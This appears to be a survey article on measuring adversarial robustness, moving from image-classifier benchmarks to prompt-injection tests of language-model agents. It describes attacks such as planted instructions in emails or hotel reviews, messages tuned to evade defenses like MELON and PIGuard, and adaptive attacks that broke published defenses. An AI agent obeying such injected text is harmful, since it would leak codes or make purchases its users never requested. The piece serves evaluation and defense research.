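# Open-ended evaluation of adversarial robustness under realistic threat models

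## Adversarial robustness and how a fixed benchmark measures it

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. Ordinary testing measures average performance on unaltered data, while robustness testing is concerned with the worst input an opponent can find. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Most current work concerns language models, but the image case is easier to state exactly.

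### The worst case inside a norm ball

Any claim of robustness depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change, can observe and can spend. For image classifiers the usual threat model is narrow enough to fit in a formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the worst-case loss as an average over images. For a collection of $n$ images it comes to

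$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For each image, the attacker picks the perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss largest, and the sum divided by $n$ averages these losses over all images. Attacking a classifier means solving this inner maximization. The idea behind adversarial training is to make the classifier robust by choosing $\theta$ so that $\rho$ is small even after the attacker has done so.

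The set $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a norm ball, meaning every perturbation whose size stays within a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p\leq\varepsilon\}$$

The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p=\infty$, size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as no change exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$, size is Euclidean length, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The most common setting is $p=\infty$ with $\varepsilon=8/255$. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker raise or lower each one by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Researchers chose limits of this size on the assumption that an altered picture of a horse would still look like a horse.

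### Counting the images that survive

Benchmarks report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so evaluators run an attack and count the images it fails to break. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point inside the ball and finds the direction to change each pixel that would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has exceeded the perturbation budget, and repeats. An image counts as broken if its label flips, but a better attack might break images that PGD does not. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

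The documentation for RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust image classifiers from Croce and colleagues, gives a small example. It uses 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a classifier trained to resist attacks at 8/255. Without any attack, the classifier gets 46 of the 50 right, a clean accuracy of 92%. A first attack makes it misclassify 19 of those 46, leaving 27 correct and a robust accuracy of 54%. A second attack, run only on those 27, changes one more to a wrong answer and lowers robust accuracy to 52%. Plain PGD had lowered accuracy only to 58% on the same images.

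The same run also yields an attack success rate (ASR), and the two figures do not add up to 100%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts an untargeted attack's successes only over images the classifier originally labelled correctly. By that rule, the two attacks together succeeded on 20 of 46 images, or 43%.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

In the years before RobustBench, each research group generally chose its own attacks and settings for testing its own defense, and the published numbers were often too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a common test called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks:

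- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximizes the usual training loss
- the same method with a different loss, which a defender cannot blunt merely by rescaling the classifier's output scores
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the output scores and no gradients

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. Using several attacks matters because a single one can fail completely on a particular defense. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Across 49 defended classifiers without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein did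 not tune the attacks to any of these defenses, so a general-purpose test that takes fairly little compute was enough to lower the earlier figures.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard built on this test. It fixes the image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), the perturbation sets (for CIFAR-10, 8/255 under the $\infty$ norm or 0.5 under the 2-norm) and the attack ensemble, and it assumes the attacker knows everything about the classifier. It excludes classifiers that behave randomly, give attackers no usable gradient, or run an optimization loop while making a prediction, since such features often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Because a defender might still tune a classifier to AutoAttack, the organizers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which a tester tailors to a particular defense, and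 they list the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each classifier.

This gave the field a ranking it could trust more than tests that researchers chose for themselves, and it made progress visible. A CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under the same attack, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The best entry from 2020 reached about 66%, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71%.

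RobustBench is now largely part of the subject's history. When Bunzel (2026) reviewed its main CIFAR-10 track in *VanillaBench*, the 98 classifiers there dated from 2018 to 2024. Bunzel also calculated that on clean images they were on average 7.59 points less accurate than undefended classifiers of the same or a similar design, a gap the leaderboard leaves implicit. In an earlier small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people's answers matched the original labels for only about 90% of the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its label. The 8/255 budget assumes that such small changes preserve the correct label. That assumption fails for those images, so a perfect score on the benchmark would mean agreeing with labels that people reject. Croce and colleagues had warned from the start that a good result does not guarantee safety in deployment, where attackers may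 do things that no norm ball describes.

### From pixels to instructions

An attacker who writes to a language model has no eight-level budget and can send any text, and the damage depends on what the model then writes or does. A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse, such as giving dangerous instructions. Prompt injection exploits a different weakness and can be direct or indirect. In a direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the system prompt, the set of instructions from the developer that an application built on a language model usually starts with. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model will read later, such as an email or a web page, and the user may not know they are there.

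Indirect injection is most serious for agents, systems in which a language model acts through software tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request, then generates a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a calendar search and a date. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model has already read, and the agent decides on its next call. Developers generally trust the system prompt and the user's request but have no reason to trust tool results. However, the model processes all of it as one sequence of text, and the markers that separate the parts do not reliably stop it from treating a sentence in an email as a command.

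### One AgentDojo test case

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this weakness in four simulated workplaces for agents: an office suite, a Slack messaging account, a bank and a travel agency.

The *user task* is an ordinary request, here to count the user's appointments on 15 May 2024 and summarize their descriptions. The *injection task* is the unwanted action that the attacker tries to make the agent perform, in this case finding a security code in the user's inbox and emailing it to an outside address. The *environment* consists of a mock inbox, calendar and cloud drive containing invented data, and 24 tools that read or change them. If the agent sends an email, the inbox changes, and later tool calls return the changed data.

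The attacker cannot message the agent directly, so their text goes into an *injection point*, a placeholder in the data where outside content could plausibly appear. AgentDojo stores the correct sequence of tool calls for every user task and uses it to find placeholders that the agent will come across. If the user asks about appointments, for example, the attacker's text goes in the calendar.

Two *checkers* then evaluate the run. One checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, based on the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run. The other checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, in this case whether the code was sent to the outside address. Both are short programs that always return the same result for the same inputs. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack it too.

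The first release has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same workplace produces 629 security cases. The collection has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

Utility is the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completes, and testers measure it with and without an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of security cases in which the attacker succeeds. With the strongest attack text in the first release, the ASR against OpenAI's GPT-4o was 47.69% (300 of 629 cases). GPT-4o's utility was 69% without an attack and 50% with one.

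Neither number means much alone. Command R+, a weaker model from Cohere, had an ASR of 0.95%, but it completed only a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection has worked on them. A low ASR can also hide the harm a defense does to utility. When they added a detector that stopped the agent at any suspected injection, it raised so many false alarms that utility fell sharply. This loss of utility from blocking legitimate content or actions is called over-defense.

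### What a suite can hold fixed

A test suite can fix or vary the attack text, the task, the environment and the attacker's goal. In the same office case, a tester could change the attack text by rewording the planted message, or change the task by replacing the question about appointments with a request to reschedule a meeting. New emails, new tools or a different workplace would change the environment. The goal would change if the attacker wanted to delete the calendar instead of stealing a code.

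A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks and tasks on every system. A dynamic suite updates its attacks, tasks or environments, or adapts them to the system under test. The office case would become dynamic if a program rewrote the planted message after every failure, even if the question and the goal stayed the same. An open-ended suite is a dynamic suite that has no preset list of cases and can keep producing new kinds of attack, task or environment. Croce and colleagues call RobustBench "open-ended" in a different sense, meaning that its leaderboard stays open to new entries.

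| | RobustBench | AgentDojo as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Fixed procedure; computes new perturbations for each classifier | Fixed message templates |
| Tasks | Fixed test images | 97 fixed user tasks |
| Environment | None | Fixed starting data; state changes as the agent acts |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label | 27 fixed injection tasks |

RobustBench counts as fixed because every entrant faces the same images, budget and procedure, although the procedure alters different pixels for each classifier. AgentDojo is harder to classify because its environment responds to what the agent does, and Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that other researchers could add tasks, defenses and adaptive attacks. But the attacks they shipped with it are four fixed templates. Each has a blank for the attacker's goal, and one also has blanks for the names of the user and the model. These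 attacks adjust less to their target than RobustBench's do.

The choice of template had a large effect on the result. Against GPT-4o, three of the templates met the attacker's goal in fewer than 6% of cases, while the fourth did so in nearly half. Counting a case as broken if any of the four broke it, much as AutoAttack does with images, raised the ASR by about another ten percentage points. A tester who had only the three weaker templates would have judged the agent fairly secure.

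AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models from six providers. Researchers also still rely on templates. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and found that 14 used automated search to improve the attack text, while defenses and benchmarks still relied mainly on handwritten messages.

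## What makes a threat model realistic

A threat model is realistic if the attacker it assumes could plausibly exist and would face roughly the same limits in deployment as in the test. GPT-4o's attack success rate on AgentDojo applies to an attacker who inserts the same message in every case and never sees the result. An attacker who could read the agent's replies and rewrite the message would probably get a different rate.

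### Five parts of a threat model

The five parts of a threat model are the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, feedback and budget. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, its defenses and its user. Access is what the attacker can change, from every pixel of an image to one field of a calendar entry. Feedback is what the attacker sees after each attempt. The budget includes the number of attempts, money, time and computing power.

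Changing any one of these changes what a score means, even if the agent and its defense stay the same. The attacker's goal is one example. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people attacked AgentDojo agents. Contestants earned points only if the agent completed both the injection task and the user's task, but the paper's main results count every attack that achieved the injection task. The contest rule suits an attacker who needs the user to notice nothing, but it is too strict for one who only wants the injection task done.

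Knowing how the defense worked raised the attacker's success rate in their tests of MELON, a defense that runs the agent twice. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated attacker with no information about MELON had an attack success rate (ASR) of 76%. With full knowledge of the design, the attacker learned to write messages that told the agent to behave innocently whenever it was summarizing, and the ASR rose to 95%.

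In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker's budget and feedback separately. Their program, also called AutoDojo, uses a language model to rewrite an injection over several rounds. They tested it on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and protected by PIGuard, a classifier that deletes sentences resembling injected instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. When they kept six rounds but gave the attacker more feedback, including why each message had failed and the score PIGuard had assigned it, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The rewriting model had concentrated on getting past the filter, and the messages that got through were worse at directing the agent.

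### The case against the norm ball

Early critics of norm-ball tests objected mainly to the limits on access. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defenses. The attacker receives an image drawn at random and may alter it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to obey such rules, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker is free to submit:

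- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: a change that nobody could detect, made to an input the attacker did not choose. They found no compelling real example.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: any change that leaves the content recognizable. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers are on the streamer's side.
- *Non-suspicious input*: anything that would look or sound genuine to a person, such as a disguise worn past security guards.
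- *Content-constrained input*: anything that carries a required payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input*: anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reviews papers whose usual example is a stop sign with tiny alterations that would fool a self-driving car. But an attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind.

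Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large perturbation under any of the usual norms. Two altered images can be the same distance from the original even though one looks much more altered than the other.

A norm-ball test is still useful, because a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against any attacker who is free to do more. A good score is harder to interpret, because real attackers may not need to stay inside the ball.

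Gilmer and colleagues also considered whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method that does not depend on the defender's model, the attacks follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can gain a considerable advantage by collecting samples and training on them. A fixed benchmark gives the defender this same advantage, but most of the defenses in their review were supposed to withstand an attacker who moves second.

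The contest announced in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) dropped both the starting image and the perturbation budget. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers may submit any image that unambiguously shows one or the other. A single confident mistake breaks the defense, and the first team to cause one wins a prize. This standard is much stricter than robust accuracy, which tolerates some errors, but the task is very narrow. The organizers acknowledged that a model might only be able to meet the standard on tasks where the right answer is never in doubt.

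### Attacks the defender has not seen

An attacker in a norm-ball test is also predictable. Defenders commonly train a classifier against the same kind of perturbation that the evaluator later uses, although in deployment they would not know which attack to expect. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures how well a defense works against attacks it was not trained on. The benchmark has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Defenders may tune their methods on eleven of these, and the other eight are reserved for the test.

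Each attack is a function $A$ that takes an image $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$ and returns an altered image:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\leq\varepsilon_A$$

In the Snow attack, for example, the settings are the brightness of individual snowflakes. In Elastic, they determine how the picture warps, and Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the picture. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and uses PGD to find the most damaging settings. A norm ball still limits the settings, but the pixels can change a great deal.

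The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy of a classifier $f$ over the eight reserved attacks, which form the set $\mathbf{A}$:

$$\text{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

The results below, in percent, cover five of the classifiers. The second column uses the standard attack on pixel values with a limit of 4/255, and the last gives accuracy under whichever reserved attack lowered it the most.

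| Classifier and training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | UA2 | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pixel changes up to 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on 2-norm changes up to 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

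Of the two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, the first does better on the pixel attack and the second does better on UA2. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails the pixel attack completely but does better than both on unforeseen attacks. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used six attacks and a different score. They found that training against larger pixel changes kept improving resistance to pixel attacks long after resistance to unforeseen attacks had begun to fall.

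UA2 averages over the eight attacks, which assumes that an attacker is equally likely to use any of them. Against ConvNeXt-V2-large, an attacker who could choose would use the JPEG attack, which alters the image in its compressed form, and would succeed every time. The eight attacks are also public now, so they remain unforeseen only as long as defenders follow the benchmark's rules. ImageNet-UA is still a fixed benchmark, because every classifier faces the same eight attacks.

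### What attackers do in practice

The attackers in all these image tests except the contest compute gradients, which requires a copy of the model or something close to it. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked at what attackers do outside the laboratory. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack.

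In network intrusion detection, a model watches traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see such a model's parameters and that its operators do not intend outsiders to query it. Many properties of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot adjust them independently. The most practical attacks in this setting are blind changes to the traffic, which require no knowledge of the model.

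Gradient-based tests can still be relevant when an attacker has no access to gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that such an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. This search would proceed much like a gradient attack, with random guesses in place of calculated ones. A gradient attack can therefore stand in for an attacker without gradients, but only if that attacker can query the detector many times.

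Unlike an altered image, an altered malware file must still run and do its damage. A malware classifier usually converts a program into a list of features, such as which system functions the program calls, and judges that list. A *feature-space* attack changes the numbers in the list, while a *problem-space* attack changes the program itself. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives three reasons why problem-space attacks are harder. There is no general way to turn a desired list of features back into a program, the edited program must keep its function, and an edit meant to change one feature may also change others.

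A test in feature space can therefore count attacks that nobody could carry out. But the need for an attack to work in practice protects defenders less than one might hope. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out formal conditions for a workable attack and describes an automated method that meets them. The method took less than two minutes on average to turn a piece of malware into a variant that evaded a classifier hardened against such attacks. Gilmer and colleagues observed that small-perturbation rules also understate what malware authors can do, since these attackers can rewrite as much of a program as they like while preserving what it does.

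Prompt injection has a similar constraint. The attacker can write anything in an email, but the text has to make the agent act, and often has to give it an exact account number or address. The messages that evaded PIGuard but didn't direct the agent failed as attacks, like malware that evades a scanner but doesn't run.

### Four current tests and their attackers

Recent evaluations of language-model agents, including those of Nasr and Ma, differ widely in what they let the attacker know and do. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents a program that writes injections using a catalogue of known techniques and reworks the ones that fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest with 464 participants.

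Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of attacker. The table includes their human contestants and two automated methods. One method is a search that keeps and modifies its best messages, and the other is an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning on how well its messages score.

| Attacker | User's task | Defense | Feedback | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Tunes the message to one user task | Varies; faced MELON both with and without knowing its design | Agent's output, a rating from 1 to 10 and, for filters, the detector's score | Up to 800 per case |
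| Nasr and colleagues, trained model | Tunes the message to one test case | Reads the method section of the defense's paper | System's output and a score | 32 sessions of 5 tries per case |
| Nasr and colleagues, people | Shown | Not told whether there is one | Live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then a verdict | Repeated tries; shorter messages earn more points |
| Ma and colleagues, AutoDojo | Unknown; one message must serve several requests | Not told; knows the general types | Number of successes | 6 rewrites, each tried on every request in the set |
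| Damianakis and Psounis, AutoPI | Known | Not told | Success or failure, and a transcript | At most 133, 529 or 601 per case, depending on the configuration |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Arena | Sees the whole conversation so far | Model names hidden | Agent's response, and a verdict on request | About 585 per participant on average, across all scenarios |

The attackers in AutoDojo, AutoPI and the Arena are all "black-box", meaning they cannot see inside the model, but the term doesn't capture most of the differences between them. AutoPI's attacker reads a full transcript after each failure and knows exactly what the user asked for. AutoDojo's attacker has neither advantage and has to write one message for several different users.

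Dziemian and colleagues say that their attackers have an easier task than real ones would, as do Damianakis and Psounis. A real attacker would have to find out separately which tools an agent has or which email it is about to read. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that their results are an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That seems too strong, since contestants were still finding new successful attacks at a steady rate when the contest ended. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful, and say their figures are neither an estimate of real-world risk nor an upper bound on what other kinds of attacker might achieve.

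### The argument for testing against the strongest attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators should be generous to the attacker on purpose. Their case, which draws on long practice in computer security, has five premises:

1. The purpose of the test is to learn whether a defense works, and how much effort it takes to break is a separate question.
2. Attackers will find out how the defense works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design.
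3. Attackers will find the computing power. A defense that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors has no real barrier, unlike a cipher that no existing computer could break.
4. The defender has to commit first, so the attacker can design an attack for that particular defense.
5. A defense that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands every weaker one.

Evaluators should use attackers who know the defense's design, adapt to it and have a large budget. Using such attackers, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

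The fifth premise holds for an ideal attacker, but evaluators only have the attackers they can build or hire. AutoDojo's attack success rate fell when the attacker received more information, although an ideal attacker could have ignored the extra information. Gilmer and colleagues call this *hardness inversion* and treat it as a sign that the attack, or the evaluation, is incomplete. In practice, the "strongest" attacker is the strongest anyone has tried. Nasr and colleagues accept this and say that an evaluation can at best fail to break a defense, which does not prove the defense secure.

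The second premise also covers less than it seems to. Kerckhoffs was writing about the design of a system, and his principle allows for a secret key that changes. A defense's design stays the same for every user, so one leak helps every later attacker. But users' requests vary, and the attacker may have no way to learn them in advance. The principle is therefore a good reason to show the attacker the paper describing a defense, but not to reveal a user's request before it is made.

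### The argument for modeling likely attackers

The opposing argument is that most real attacks should be cheaper and cruder than those in a worst-case test. People who want to steal money or spread malware will take the cheapest route that works, as with the stop sign. Attempts cost money, and as Damianakis and Psounis note, each failure is another chance to be caught. An attacker who needs 800 tries against a bank's assistant may be blocked after ten. Also, few outsiders know what tools or defenses a deployed agent has.

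Defenses also have drawbacks. In most of the tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by roughly a third to a half. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many attacks PIGuard would stop, which a worst-case ASR doesn't measure. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an imperfect malware classifier can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tested, consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

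A threat model based only on what attackers do now can miss how they respond to defenses. If no attackers compute gradients today, that may be because simpler methods still work. Once a defense stops those methods, attackers with enough at stake have a reason to try harder ones. Evidence about current attacks is also limited because unnoticed attacks go unrecorded.

An attacker with a low budget can still mount a strong attack. Ma and colleagues released a library of injections that AutoDojo had already optimized, and anyone can reuse such messages without repeating the search. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of the target, where failures attract no attention. *How to Train your Antivirus* notes that malware developed against one classifier can evade another, so the copy need not be exact.

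### One hotel review

Suppose an attacker posts one review on a travel site and hides in it an instruction meant to make AI assistants book a room at the attacker's hotel. Thousands of travellers may send assistants to read the page, some to find the cheapest room and others to check the parking, but all the assistants read the same text. The attacker can count the bookings that arrive but cannot see the assistants that ignored the instruction.

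A worst-case test that tunes its message to each user's request would search for one review that hijacks the assistant of a traveller who wants parking, and another that hijacks the assistant of a traveller who wants a cheap room. A high attack success rate would be good evidence that the defense is unreliable, but it would overstate what this attacker can do, because the attacker has to choose one review for all users.

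Ma and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4o-mini, protected by PIGuard, in AgentDojo's travel cases. AutoDojo's usual attacker, who learns only how many requests a message hijacked, succeeded in 12 of 140 cases (8.6%). An attacker who could see the result for each user task separately and optimize against it succeeded in 22 (15.7%). The difference is only ten cases in a single run, so it is imprecise, but it suggests that knowing the individual user helps an attacker considerably.

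The broader argument that effort and risk deter attackers is also weak here. Fear of detection would restrain someone who sends hundreds of messages to a bank's assistant, but it matters much less when one post reaches every reader and a failed injection may leave no sign that the traveller would notice. Moderators might delete the review, which limits how many versions the attacker can try in public, but not how many they can test on a private copy. Even a low ASR can do considerable harm at this scale. If the review succeeded at the 8.6% rate with 1,000 travellers, 86 would have a booking they never asked for.

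A tester should therefore assume that this attacker knows the defense's design and can practice extensively in private, but does not know the users' requests. The attacker should develop one review on one set of requests, and the tester should score it on a set the attacker has not seen. Of the four evaluations, AutoDojo comes closest to this setup because a single message has to work for several users, but its attacker does not know which defense is in place.

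## Attackers that adapt to the defense

An adaptive attack is one revised in response to how a particular system or defense behaves. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a strict definition for people who test defenses. The attacker builds the attack after the designers have fully specified the defense, uses what is known about it, and obeys only the limits in the threat model. If the designers then change the defense, the attacker may adapt again.

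Some later work sets a looser standard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts an attack as adaptive if a program tries injections on the deployed defense, observes the results and rewrites the text accordingly, even if the attacker never reads a description of the defense. Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows the defense's design, as they did against MELON.

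AutoAttack is a strong attack but not an adaptive one, because it follows the same procedure whatever the defense. An adaptive attacker would change the procedure itself, for example by choosing a different quantity to maximize. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined four defenses that AutoAttack's creators had also tested. AutoAttack had succeeded only partly against two of them, and the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to those two broke them completely.

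A large collection of old attacks is not adaptive, even if each one was adaptive when it was written, because the designers of a new filter already know the messages that were written to get past earlier ones. An adaptive attack also doesn't have to be original. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques and fitted them to each defense.

### Why a fixed set of attacks cannot establish robustness

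A defense is robust under a threat model if even the best attack that the threat model allows will fail. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all allowed attacks and $\mathcal{F}$ the smaller set in a fixed benchmark. If $B(a)$ is the set of test cases that attack $a$ breaks, out of $N$ cases in total, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl|\bigcup_{a\in\mathcal{F}}B(a)\Bigr|\;\leq\;\frac{1}{N}\Bigl|\bigcup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}B(a)\Bigr|$$

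A benchmark measures only the left side, the share of cases that at least one benchmark attack breaks. Robustness concerns the right side, the share that at least one allowed attack breaks. The benchmark's attacks are a sample of what worked in the past, usually against other systems, so they may be a poor guide to what would work on a new one.

Designers can also see the sample, so they can train a model on the benchmark's attacks or keep adjusting a defense until those attacks fail. In the extreme case, a filter could delete the exact messages in $\mathcal{F}$ and let everything else through, which would bring the left side to zero and leave the right side almost unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues state the general point as an informal theorem: for any attack an evaluator proposes, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. Training on known attacks can have a similar effect to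 the filter's that is harder to spot. A low score on a fixed set can therefore come from real robustness or from a close fit to the set.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can't establish that a defense is strong, but a high attack success rate does show that it is weak. Tramèr and colleagues therefore still recommend such tests to check that simple attacks fail.

### Two rounds of broken image defenses

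Image researchers ran into this problem with defenses that disrupted the attacker's search but left the classifier's weaknesses in place. PGD uses a gradient to choose how to change each pixel, so it fails when the gradient is useless, even if damaging perturbations still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this *obfuscated gradients* and describe three causes. Some defenses include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others behave randomly, so the gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. Others run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

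Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the classifier, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly, under the threat model set in each paper.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, much as the height of the mercury marks a temperature. The row changes in jumps, so no gradient can pass through it. The designers wrote a version of PGD for these inputs, and their classifier kept 50% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as usual but replaced the encoding with a smooth function when they calculated the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% under the same perturbation budget.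 The designers had also reported 80% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

Adversarial training by itself withstood this round of attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it is still robust in tests but scales poorly to larger models.

By 2020 most designers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defenses, and Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts only three whose designers had not tried such an attack. But all thirteen turned out to be much weaker than their papers had reported. Designers had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defense, without working out how to change it for the new one.

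Even a carefully designed test could go wrong in a small detail. One defense combined an ordinary classifier with a separate detector for each class. The classifier named a class, and that class's detector then accepted or rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and at first expected the defense to hold. But after fooling the classifier, the designers' attack raised the detector scores of the wrong classes in general, even though only the named class's detector could reject the image. This wasted much of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues' attack picked one wrong class, made the classifier name it, and then targeted only that class's detector. Repeating this for every wrong class and keeping the best result reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

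Carlini partly blames incentives for weak testing of defenses. A researcher who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to spend more time breaking it, because a broken defense is hard to publish. Carlini does not accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose. Good attacks take time and experience, and many reviewers cannot tell when a test is too weak.

### Twelve language-model defenses

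Language models made adaptive testing harder. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that there is usually no norm ball to search, and that gradients are less useful for text because it changes in whole words or word pieces. Whether an answer is harmful is also partly a matter of judgment. Many researchers went back to replaying old attacks, or ran general-purpose ones without adapting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this situation worse than the state of image research a decade earlier.

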